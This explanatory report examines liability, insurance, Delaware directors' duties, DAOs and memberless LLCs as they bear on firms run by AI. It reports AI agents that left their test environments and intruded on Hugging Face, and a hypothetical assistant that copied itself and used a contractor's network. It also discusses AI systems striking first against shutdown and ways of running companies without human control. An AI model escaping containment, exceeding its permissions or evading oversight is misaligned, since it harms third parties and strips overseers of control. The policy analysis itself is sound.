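A firm can pay, through its insurance premiums, for all the harm it causes and still have no financial reason to be careful. If its premium is $300,000 with or without a human reviewer, dismissing the reviewer does not raise it. Whether the firm keeps the reviewer depends on how much its costs rise when it makes more errors. Fines, punitive damages and bad publicity can instead make errors cost a firm more than the harm they cause.

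In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, and it refused the refund. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and argued the case without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

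Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The decision does not bind other courts, though its reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere. It compensated only one passenger, 15 months after the flights. If nine others had received the same advice and given up after the first refusal, Air Canada would have paid for about a tenth of the harm.

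### Which liability rule rewards a reviewer

Under *negligence*, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays however careful it was. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by Judge Learned Hand's test, which treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

The table applies both rules to the earlier claims example, in which review costs $5 per claim, including the cost of waiting, and working without a reviewer adds $0.50 to other costs. It assumes that every customer recovers in full wherever the law allows.

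| Unreviewed error rate | Rule | Cost per claim with a reviewer | Cost per claim without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Negligence | $5.00 | $20.50 |
| 1% | Strict liability | $13.00 | $20.50 |
| 0.5% | Negligence | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| 0.5% | Strict liability | $13.00 | $10.50 |

With the original software, review costs $5 and prevents $12 of harm, so a firm that goes without it is negligent. The autonomous firm therefore pays for its errors under either rule. Under strict liability, but not under negligence, the human-directed firm also pays for the errors its reviewer misses. A reviewer therefore saves a firm more under negligence, where she is worth keeping once customers recover 22.5% of what the law allows them, compared with 37.5% under strict liability.

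Better software reverses this, because review now costs $5 and prevents only $2 of harm. Leaving it out is therefore no longer negligent, and the autonomous firm pays for none of the $10 of harm per claim that its errors cause. Under strict liability, the firm still gains by dismissing the reviewer, but it pays the $10 and so has a reason to improve the software further.

The figures for negligence also depend on how courts treat causation. The reviewer would have caught six of every ten errors, but nobody can tell which six. A civil claimant usually has to show that the negligence more likely than not caused the loss, so each of the ten customers could argue that the reviewer would probably have caught the error. If she would have caught only four in ten, all ten claims might fail.

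Another weakness of negligence is that a court can more easily see whether a firm employed a reviewer than whether she was paying attention. Employing an adjuster who approves everything unread might still help the firm defend itself in court. Under strict liability, an adjuster saves the firm money only if she catches errors.

Courts deciding what is reasonable also look at what other firms do. If most insurers have stopped having people review small claims, another insurer that stops will look normal, so the protection that negligence law gives human-directed firms weakens as autonomous ones spread. But a firm can follow industry custom and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried them. Similar reasoning could one day count against human review, if software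 alone makes fewer mistakes than software with a person correcting it.

### Blaming the software

A firm could avoid liability for negligence if courts let it blame the software. This would favour autonomous firms because they could argue that nobody was at fault, whereas a court can examine the mistakes of an employee who reviews the software's work.

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

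The section does not make anyone strictly liable. A claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground, and the defendant can dispute causation, argue that someone else was at fault or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The argument about foreseeability could become more plausible as agents plan more of their own work, since a firm may not have expected what its agent did. A court could still find that some kind of misconduct was foreseeable, even if the particular act was not.

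### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply strict liability to software by treating it as a product, so people harmed by a defect need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover products that firms first sell or put into use after December 8, 2026. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so an insurer cannot avoid the rules by building its own claims system.

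The directive addresses several of the points at which claims fail. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose its evidence, and if the firm does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the firm then has to disprove it. Manufacturers remain responsible for faulty updates and missing safety updates while they control the software. They cannot exclude any of these rules by contract.

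But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and loss of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's AI agent, whose losses the bank leaves with the client. If an insurer's software wrongly refused a customer's $2,000 claim, she would get nothing under the directive, though she might have a case if the delay let mould spread and made her ill. Much of the work that autonomous firms could do most easily, such as trading, paying bills and giving financial advice, causes mainly financial losses, which contract law and national negligence rules still govern.

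A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter a great deal for AI systems that surprise their developers. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it.

Many countries will be late in writing the directive into national law. By last summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Reed Smith found no public progress in five others, including Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive generally does not bind private companies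 until a country passes its own law, so some victims will have to rely on the old rules for now.

A separate directive would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for the directive's return, while the centre-right argued that the EU's AI Act is enough.

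### When AI agents broke into other companies

The renewed interest in liability follows several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents left their test environments and intruded on other companies' systems. In the best known, OpenAI agents intruded on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

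Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI needed nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible for the incident. Hugging Face could call the FBI, but a small business might never learn whose agent had copied its files. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many such incidents may never become public.

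Whether OpenAI was careless depends partly on how one describes the events. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word makes the intrusion sound like something nobody could have prevented. They count about nine weeks between the first warning signs and the shutdown, during which staff repeatedly let the tests continue. If that account is right, a court could find negligence by examining what the managers knew and decided, without needing a new theory of machine behaviour.

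The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries, and Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks. In September, an advocacy group sued OpenAI in California, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The group wants a court order, rather than damages, to keep OpenAI's agents out of other companies' systems. Such an order could change OpenAI's conduct but would not make the company pay for the harm already done.

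So far, officials have proposed more liability rules than they have adopted. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that lawmakers should consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, a category American courts apply to work, such as blasting, that stays dangerous however careful people are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

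Accidents during testing may also fall outside product liability rules. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither sold the product nor put it into service. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes responsibility for harm before commercial release as one of the main questions in the European debate.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for every mistake an insurer makes with its model may prefer to handle insurance claims itself, since it would then control how the model is used and keep the profit. The independent, human-directed claims business would then have to compete with its former supplier.

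### Firms with little to lose

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns. A firm that can pay $1 million treats a $100 million loss as a $1 million loss, because it goes bankrupt either way. Suppose its software has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm expects to pay only $1,000. It will not spend $20,000 a year on a person who would prevent the disaster. A rival with $50 million in assets expects to pay $50,000 a year, so it will hire her.

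The poorer firm has lower costs because it could never pay for the damage. Autonomous firms may often be in this position, since a company that rents its computing and employs nobody needs very little capital. A large company could also put its riskiest autonomous work into a subsidiary with few assets, though courts sometimes make the parent pay. A firm with nothing to lose has even less reason to pay for safeguards than the broker Knight Capital, which neglected a cheap one despite having a lot to lose.

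An agent without an owner would pay for none of the harm it causes. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability cannot reach such agents. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a tax-filing program that keeps serving customers and collecting fees after all record of its owner is lost. Nobody can easily tax its income, so it can undercut programs whose owners do pay tax. It would have the same advantage over programs whose owners pay damages. Fagan proposes giving ownership to whoever first takes control of an untraceable program, and adding a bounty if ownership is not enough of an incentive. Tax authorities and courts could then reach the program again, but earlier victims would not be compensated unless the new owner also took on the old debts.

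Governments already require drivers to buy insurance because some could not pay for a serious crash themselves. A similar rule for autonomous firms, or a minimum capital requirement, would remove much of the poorer firm's advantage. The EU directive instead allows member states to compensate people whom an insolvent manufacturer cannot pay, preferably without public money. A compensation fund helps victims, but if every firm in an industry pays the same levy, careful firms subsidise careless ones.

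### What insurance charges for

An insurer sets a premium by multiplying how often it expects to pay by how much it expects to pay each time, then adding its expenses and profit. If the insurer expects to pay for 20% of the harm caused by the original claims software, its expected payout is $4 per claim without a reviewer and $1.60 with one. If payouts account for 70% of each premium, the premiums are about $5.70 and $2.30 per claim.

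The reviewer therefore saves $3.40 in premium per claim, less than the $5 she costs. Her savings would cover her cost only if the insurer expected to pay for at least about 29% of the harm. Premiums reflect the weaknesses of liability law, so an autonomous firm whose customers rarely sue will get a cheap policy.

The insurer also has to know whether the reviewer does her job. If she prevents many small errors, the firm's claims record will show it within a year or two and the insurer can lower the premium. If she is there to prevent one disaster in 50 years, the record will look the same with or without her.

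#### One model, many clients

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. The insurer can therefore promise to pay every claim while holding fairly little money in reserve.

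If all 1,000 clients use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To cover those claims, it needs about $1 billion available instead of $20 million. If investors want 8% a year for providing that money, the premium per client rises from about $12,000 to about $90,000, before expenses.

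A failure in a shared model would rarely cause losses at every client that uses it, because firms give the model different instructions and tasks. But an insurer may not know which of its clients share a model, and selling part of the risk to another insurer helps less if that insurer's clients use the model too. A person who can stop the software when the same error keeps recurring could limit these losses, so an insurer worried about them should care more about who has that power than about who approves each decision.

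#### Exclusions and specialist policies

Some insurers have responded by refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. The exclusions were written by Verisk, which drafts many of the industry's forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

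An exclusion this broad treats an autonomous firm the same as one in which people approve every decision, so it gives neither a reason to keep a human reviewer. A large firm that loses its cover has to pay for AI mistakes itself and may become more careful, but a firm with few assets can carry on as before, and its victims lose the insurer that would have paid them.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London that pays out if a system performs markedly worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring AI outcomes to become a business of its own, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service".

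No public evidence appears to show that human oversight lowers the price of any of these policies. Insurers may ask about oversight when they assess a client, but none seems to have published premiums for the same system with and without human approval. Cyber insurance suggests that they could come to reward it. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers began to require clients to protect their accounts with a second login step. But a reviewer's attention is much harder to check than a login step, which an insurer can confirm in minutes. Insurers may therefore reward a working off-switch, or tests of whether reviewers catch planted errors, sooner than they reward human approval itself.

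### What Delaware law expects of directors

The company bears the cost of customers' claims and insurance premiums, but its directors can also be sued over how they supervise it. Under the law of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, the board has final responsibility for managing the business, so directors can delegate decisions but not that responsibility.

The *duty of care* requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Delaware courts rarely question business decisions that directors make in good faith and with reasonable information, and they find a breach only in cases of gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors breached the duty by approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without studying its value. The next year, Delaware allowed companies to protect directors from paying damages for such breaches, and most large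 companies now do.

The *duty of oversight* comes from *Caremark* (1996). Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Courts treat such a breach as disloyalty, so a company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, the most important risk in its business.

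#### Delegating without monitoring

An insurance company's board could breach this duty if it let AI settle all claims and set up no way to learn of unlawful refusals. The risk would be greater if regulators had complained in writing and the directors had ignored them. But these cases do not require a person to approve each claim. A board that receives monthly audits, investigates complaints and can stop the software has probably met the duty, even if the company employs no adjusters.

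The duty also applies much more to preventing illegal conduct than to preventing losses. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the danger of its investments in risky mortgages, because judging business risk is the directors' job. A board whose pricing software ruins the company might likewise escape liability if using the software was legal.

#### Relying on a better decision-maker

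Directors could argue that they do their job best by following a system that outperforms people. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Since the statute describes an outside expert as a "person", it may not cover advice taken directly from software. A board can reduce this risk by having an officer or consultant test the system and report on it. This still requires at least one person, who may only need to examine the system once a quarter.

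A duty to use AI is less likely. A shareholder could compare a board that refuses reliable software to the tug owners held liable for not having radios, but that was an ordinary negligence case, and Delaware law gives directors far more freedom. A board that kept human adjusters because it valued customers' trust would almost certainly win in court. Its directors might still lose their seats, since shareholders who want higher profits can vote them out.

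Fagan expects the duties of care and loyalty to matter less as companies approach full automation, because those duties govern human discretion, which would shrink. In his account, a manager would come to resemble a trustee who protects the company's property. He also accepts that no corporation yet operates without managerial discretion, because unforeseen events keep making fixed instructions obsolete. Until that changes, a board that hands everything over to AI can still be sued for that decision, and an AI exclusion in its directors' insurance could leave its members to pay their own lawyers.

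Directors' duties nevertheless do little to discourage most autonomy. Shareholders bring the lawsuits for breach of these duties, and any damages usually go to the company. If unsupervised software is lawful and profitable but treats customers badly, shareholders have little to complain about. If a company's only owner is also its only director, there may be nobody with a reason to sue.

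## Companies controlled by software and what the law lets them do

If one person is a company's only owner and only director, that person could still switch its software off. In some US states, it may be possible to create a company with no such person. Such a company would be an extreme kind of autonomous firm, because nobody inside it could restore human approval.

### What a business needs from the law

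A business has to own things, hold money, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its investors usually want limited liability, which means they can lose what they put in but do not owe the business's debts. An AI system cannot do these things or offer limited liability in its own right, because the law does not treat it as a person. If software "buys" a van, the van belongs to the person or company the software acts for. But an ordinary company can do all of these things and offer limited liability, and software can make the company's decisions.

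| Need | AI system by itself | Company run by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Cannot hold title | The company holds title |
| Making contracts | Can agree terms, but only for someone else | The company is the party |
| Banking | Cannot open an account | The company can, if a person passes the bank's checks |
| Suing and being sued | Cannot appear in court | The company appears through a lawyer |
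| Limited liability | Has no investors to protect | Investors risk only what they put in |

Legal personhood for AI would make the system the owner, the contracting party and the defendant. When a system operates through a company instead, the company is the legal person and the system has no rights. Andon Labs' shop and Skyfall's acquired businesses both rely on ordinary companies with human owners, and the lack of AI personhood is hardly an obstacle for firms like these.

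### Contracts that nobody reads

US law already lets software make contracts without human approval. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

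In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that contracts made by software were binding even though the price was about 250 times the market rate. A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine in 2017 had led some customers' accounts to buy ether from the trading firm B2C2 at that price. No person took part in the trades, and Quoine reversed them the next day. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software.

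These rules suit a human-owned autonomous firm well because its software can sign a thousand contracts an hour and each one binds the firm, but they do not help a program that is not acting for a person or company.

### A company with no members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a way to give such a program a company. A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible US business form whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in a private operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

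1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. She leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The software is still not a legal person. The LLC owns the property and makes the contracts, while the operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The software can be simple, such as a program that sells online storage. But it must be able to respond to lawsuits, because a company that ignores one will usually lose by default. The founder could prepare for this by hiring a lawyer on retainer before she leaves.

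The last step is the controversial one. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for many state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Even if he is wrong, dissolution only begins the closing of the company, which can take years, and the company can still sell property and go to court in the meantime.

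Scherer (2018) disputes this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, arguing that a company without members is no longer an LLC because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that another section of the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time without members, and that a definition should not override that section. Virginia's law even allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default time limit for finding some. But such provisions mainly serve "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance for later use. They show that legislators accepted a gap in membership, but not that they intended the gap to be permanent.

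Scherer also expects judges to reject a memberless company as absurd. Bayern answers that by the time anyone sues, the company may have done a great deal of ordinary business. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when it is worth $390,000. Nobody has obviously been wronged, and cancelling the sale would give the seller a $40,000 gain. This is a good answer for a harmless homeowner, but a judge would have a much stronger reason to look for a person behind the company if it had defrauded its customers. No court appears to have decided the question.

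Bayern proposes two alternatives in case judges insist that an LLC have members. The founder can create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or she can recruit members who have no practical power. Suppose an LLC has 1,000 members, mostly strangers, and any change needs 990 votes. If she pays 20 of them to vote against everything, no proposal can get more than 980 votes.

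A simpler arrangement is for the founder to stay on as the only member and let the software run the business without interfering. Bayern considers this fragile because the founder could rewrite the agreement and take the money at any time. Most founders will like the arrangement because it leaves them that power. Someone who builds a profitable claims business has little reason to give it away, so ordinary profit-seeking will produce many autonomous firms with owners and few without.

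An ownerless company could still compete hard once it existed. If a rival with $1 million in sales has to earn $100,000 a year for its owners, a company with no owners could charge 10% less and break even. But it could not raise money by selling shares that carried real control, and nobody would have a financial stake in rescuing it when its software failed.

### Human directors who decide nothing

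Corporations have stricter rules than LLCs. Delaware requires every director to be a human being, and Britain requires at least one human director. Bayern accepted that this prevents a corporation from running without people.

Under Delaware law, a board manages a corporation unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) describes testing this exception by registering BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it had no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware accepted the certificate and later an annual report that named no director, and it still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. But registration officials mainly process forms, so their acceptance does not settle how a court would read the statute.

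Hiring a human director who follows instructions is easier. *Nominee directors* lend their names to companies that other people control, and their contracts often require them to obey instructions and resign on request. LoPucki reports that the busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year and divided the time equally among 4,000 companies would spend half an hour on each.

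A director who simply obeys the software breaches her duty to act in the company's interests, but if software also controls the shares, there may be no shareholder to object. The rule that directors must be natural persons therefore ensures that a company names a human director, but not that a human makes its decisions. The rule works better in companies that sell shares to the public, because investors expect well-known directors and securities law requires large shareholders to identify themselves. LoPucki concludes that software could secretly control such a company only through securities fraud.

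### When there is no company around the code

A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a group that manages a fund or service through programs on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers. These programs, called smart contracts, hold the money and carry out routine transactions, such as collecting interest on a loan. People who own the DAO's tokens vote on spending and rule changes. They usually have one vote per token, so a few large investors can outvote thousands of small ones. In many DAOs, a handful of people also hold keys that let them pause or replace the code.

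So a DAO is often less autonomous than its name suggests. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the code of an early one, called The DAO, to divert about a third of its roughly $150 million. The code had allowed the withdrawals, but most of the people who ran the Ethereum blockchain agreed to alter its records and return the money.

Many DAOs never registered a company, partly because their founders hoped that an organisation made of code would have nobody to sue. Courts have instead looked for the people involved. If a court treats a DAO as a general partnership, each partner can be liable for all its debts, so someone with 1% of the tokens could owe the whole amount.

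The Ooki DAO ran a trading service that a company called bZeroX had built. The company transferred control to token holders in 2021, after one of its founders presented the move as protection against regulation. In September 2022, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined bZeroX and its two founders $250,000 for offering illegal trading, and sued the DAO for continuing it. The agency delivered the court papers through an online forum and the help chat on the DAO's website. The judge later told the agency to serve the founders too, as token holders.

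After nobody appeared for the DAO, the federal court in San Francisco held in June 2023 that it was an unincorporated association that could be sued, imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered its website to close. In a separate case over a $55 million theft from the same service, a judge in San Diego allowed customers to pursue negligence claims against token holders as partners.

The Lido DAO case extended the risk to large investors. Lido pools customers' ether and earns fees by helping to run Ethereum. A man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. In November 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that he had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership, with the investment firms Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly among its partners. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth investor because the complaint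 did not show that this investor helped run Lido. The ruling only let the case proceed, but it suggests that investors who help govern a DAO take on more risk than passive ones.

Wyoming's 2021 statute lets a DAO register as a kind of LLC, which protects token holders from its debts. The original version allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed", but a 2022 amendment gave management to the members, either alone or together with smart contracts. The smart contracts must also be updatable. In 2024, Wyoming added a form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members, which can own property, make contracts and appear in court in their own names.

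The token holders in these cases were people and investment firms, and most DAOs are not run by AI. But an AI system that did business without a company would expose its users and backers to the same liability. Founders of autonomous firms therefore have a strong reason to register a company, which also gives victims someone to sue.

### Laws that say AI is not a person

Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Idaho's and Utah's laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

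Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists companies that had named AI-powered robots as chief executives among the sponsors' reasons. Such laws have support from members of both parties. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democratic legislator in Kentucky is proposing a similar law, which would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

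The Regulatory Review objects that these laws permanently settle whether AI is conscious while the science is still unresolved. It suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. For business purposes, however, consciousness does not matter, since companies have long been legal persons and nobody thinks they are conscious.

That is also why the bans barely affect autonomous firms. Tennessee's definition of a person still includes corporations, according to the tracker LegiPlex, so software can keep making decisions for a corporation. Even in Bayern's memberless LLC, the legal person is the company rather than the software.

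A bill in Ohio would go further by prohibiting companies from appointing an AI system to a management role and preventing AI from owning property, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). The bill was still pending in June 2026. It could stop an Ohio company from calling its software the chief executive, but the company could give the title to an employee who always follows the software's advice.

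### Registries that compete for companies

Even a strict state can control only the companies registered there, because a business can usually register in one place, operate in another, and keep the first place's rules on who may own and manage it. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did all its business in Denmark, even though its owners had chosen Britain to avoid Danish capital requirements. In a post on Oxford's law faculty blog, Bayern (2019) concludes that if one jurisdiction permits companies without human control, they can probably operate in others too.

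LoPucki expects competition between governments to make this worse. States and countries earn fees by registering companies, and companies tend to prefer fewer restrictions. A state that banned control by software would lose fees to those that allowed it, and the companies would still do business within its borders. They could move their registration without moving equipment or staff.

Software can also copy itself. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithm-controlled companies. A program that forms a company in all ten would keep one on average. If the ten decisions are independent, it has about a 65% chance of keeping at least one. In practice, governments often copy one another's laws, which would lower that chance.

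LoPucki's forecast for disclosure rules has proved partly right. He thought US legislation to reveal companies' real owners had little chance, but Congress passed such a law in 2021. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, the law's main target.

A claims business registered in a permissive state may still need a licence where its customers live, and the authorities there can seize its local assets. LoPucki accepts that governments have these powers over foreign companies but notes that they have rarely used them to regulate who controls a company. Competition between registries therefore makes it easier to form a company without human control than to run one in a regulated industry.

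### The case for giving AI property and contract rights

Some scholars think the law should allow companies run by AI, because punishing people will not be enough to control AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up her home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, others deny responsibility, and nobody can say how many were involved.

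One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would have human owners but be run by AI. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate to count legally. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $500. A court could then trace each action to a company and its owners.

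An A-corp would also own assets that the law could take away. Arbel and colleagues reason that an AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so it will avoid conduct that risks a large fine and be careful about which agents it trusts with the company's assets. They expect A-corps that choose badly to lose their resources and close, leaving those whose agents work towards the same goals. The argument assumes only that AI responds to incentives, whether or not it is conscious.

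LoPucki believes the opposite, that software in control of a company cannot be deterred, because it does not fear punishment and can survive as a copy elsewhere. Which view is right depends on whether an AI system cares about keeping a particular company's resources and has enough of them to lose. Market selection would not make up for a lack of deterrence, since it favours well-organised A-corps whether or not their goals are good for anyone else. Arbel and colleagues expect that too few firms would adopt the A-corp form voluntarily, so governments would have to require it.

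In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue more broadly that if people can switch off or retrain a capable AI system at will, and it has different goals from theirs, each side may do better by striking first. They argue that giving AI systems rights to own property and enforce contracts would mean both sides had something to lose from conflict. Suppose an AI system could gain the equivalent of $50 million by seizing resources, or $10 million a year by trading. Trade is the better choice if the system expects it to last more than five years and values later income as much as earlier income.

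That incentive lasts only while people have something the system would buy and can stop it from taking everything. The rights could also weaken people's position over time, because software that never dies or retires could keep accumulating wealth. A more modest argument for contract rights, which does not depend on any of this, is that a roofer needs someone to sue if an ownerless program hires him and does not pay.

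Fagan would keep AI as property and make sure it always has an owner, even when no record of one survives, as with the tax-filing program described earlier. Some owners might deliberately destroy the record so they can use a program's services without paying tax on its income.

If a program has a traceable creator, Fagan applies *accession*, the rule that the owner of a cow also owns her calf. An agent created by another agent would therefore belong to the first agent's owner. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own such an agent, because no person asked for it. If the creator is untraceable, Fagan would give the program to the owner of the server it runs on, provided only one person or company uses that server. Only such programs on a cloud company's shared computers would go to whoever first takes control of them by gaining decrypted access.

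This last rule could reward hackers for breaking into software that only looks abandoned. A court would need a reliable way to tell software with no owner from software whose owner wants to remain private.

An A-corp and Fagan's rules both keep a human owner who can collect the firm's profits and, at least in principle, pay for the harm it causes, and neither would let an AI system own itself. But the owner doesn't have to make any decisions, so both are compatible with fully autonomous firms.

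### Where the barrier is

Banks may stop more ownerless companies than company law does. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the political scientist J.C. Sharman asked 54 company-formation firms to set up a company for him without certified proof of identity. Seventeen agreed, but only two would also supply an anonymous bank account. In a later test, Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none.

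Those results are more than a decade old, and banks have since become stricter. Since 2018, US banks have generally had to identify each person who owns at least 25% of a company opening an account, and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. A memberless LLC has no owner to name, but it would still have to name a manager. It could hire a nominee, but she would have to mislead the bank about her role and might be able to empty the account.

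Cryptocurrency avoids this check because any program that holds the right digital key can spend the money. This is why Bayern's original proposal began with Bitcoin. A business that buys computing and sells data might manage with cryptocurrency alone, but one that rents a shop or pays staff would need ordinary money, and most exchanges that convert between the two ask for identification. The company would also depend on a cloud provider, which can close an account much faster than a court can dissolve a company.

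Banks, payment firms and platforms designed these checks mainly to prevent fraud and money laundering. They identify who owns and controls a company, but not whether that person reviews its decisions. An owner with a valid passport can open an account, connect the software and never look at a transaction. The checks can therefore keep out companies that no person owns or controls, but they do little to protect human-directed firms from autonomous rivals with ordinary owners.

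Identity checks could also weaken if AI-run companies become valuable customers. One of Sharman's anonymous companies, registered in Nevada, opened an online account with one of the five largest US banks. The bank asked only for a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address.

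## Rules that require a person and how they hold up

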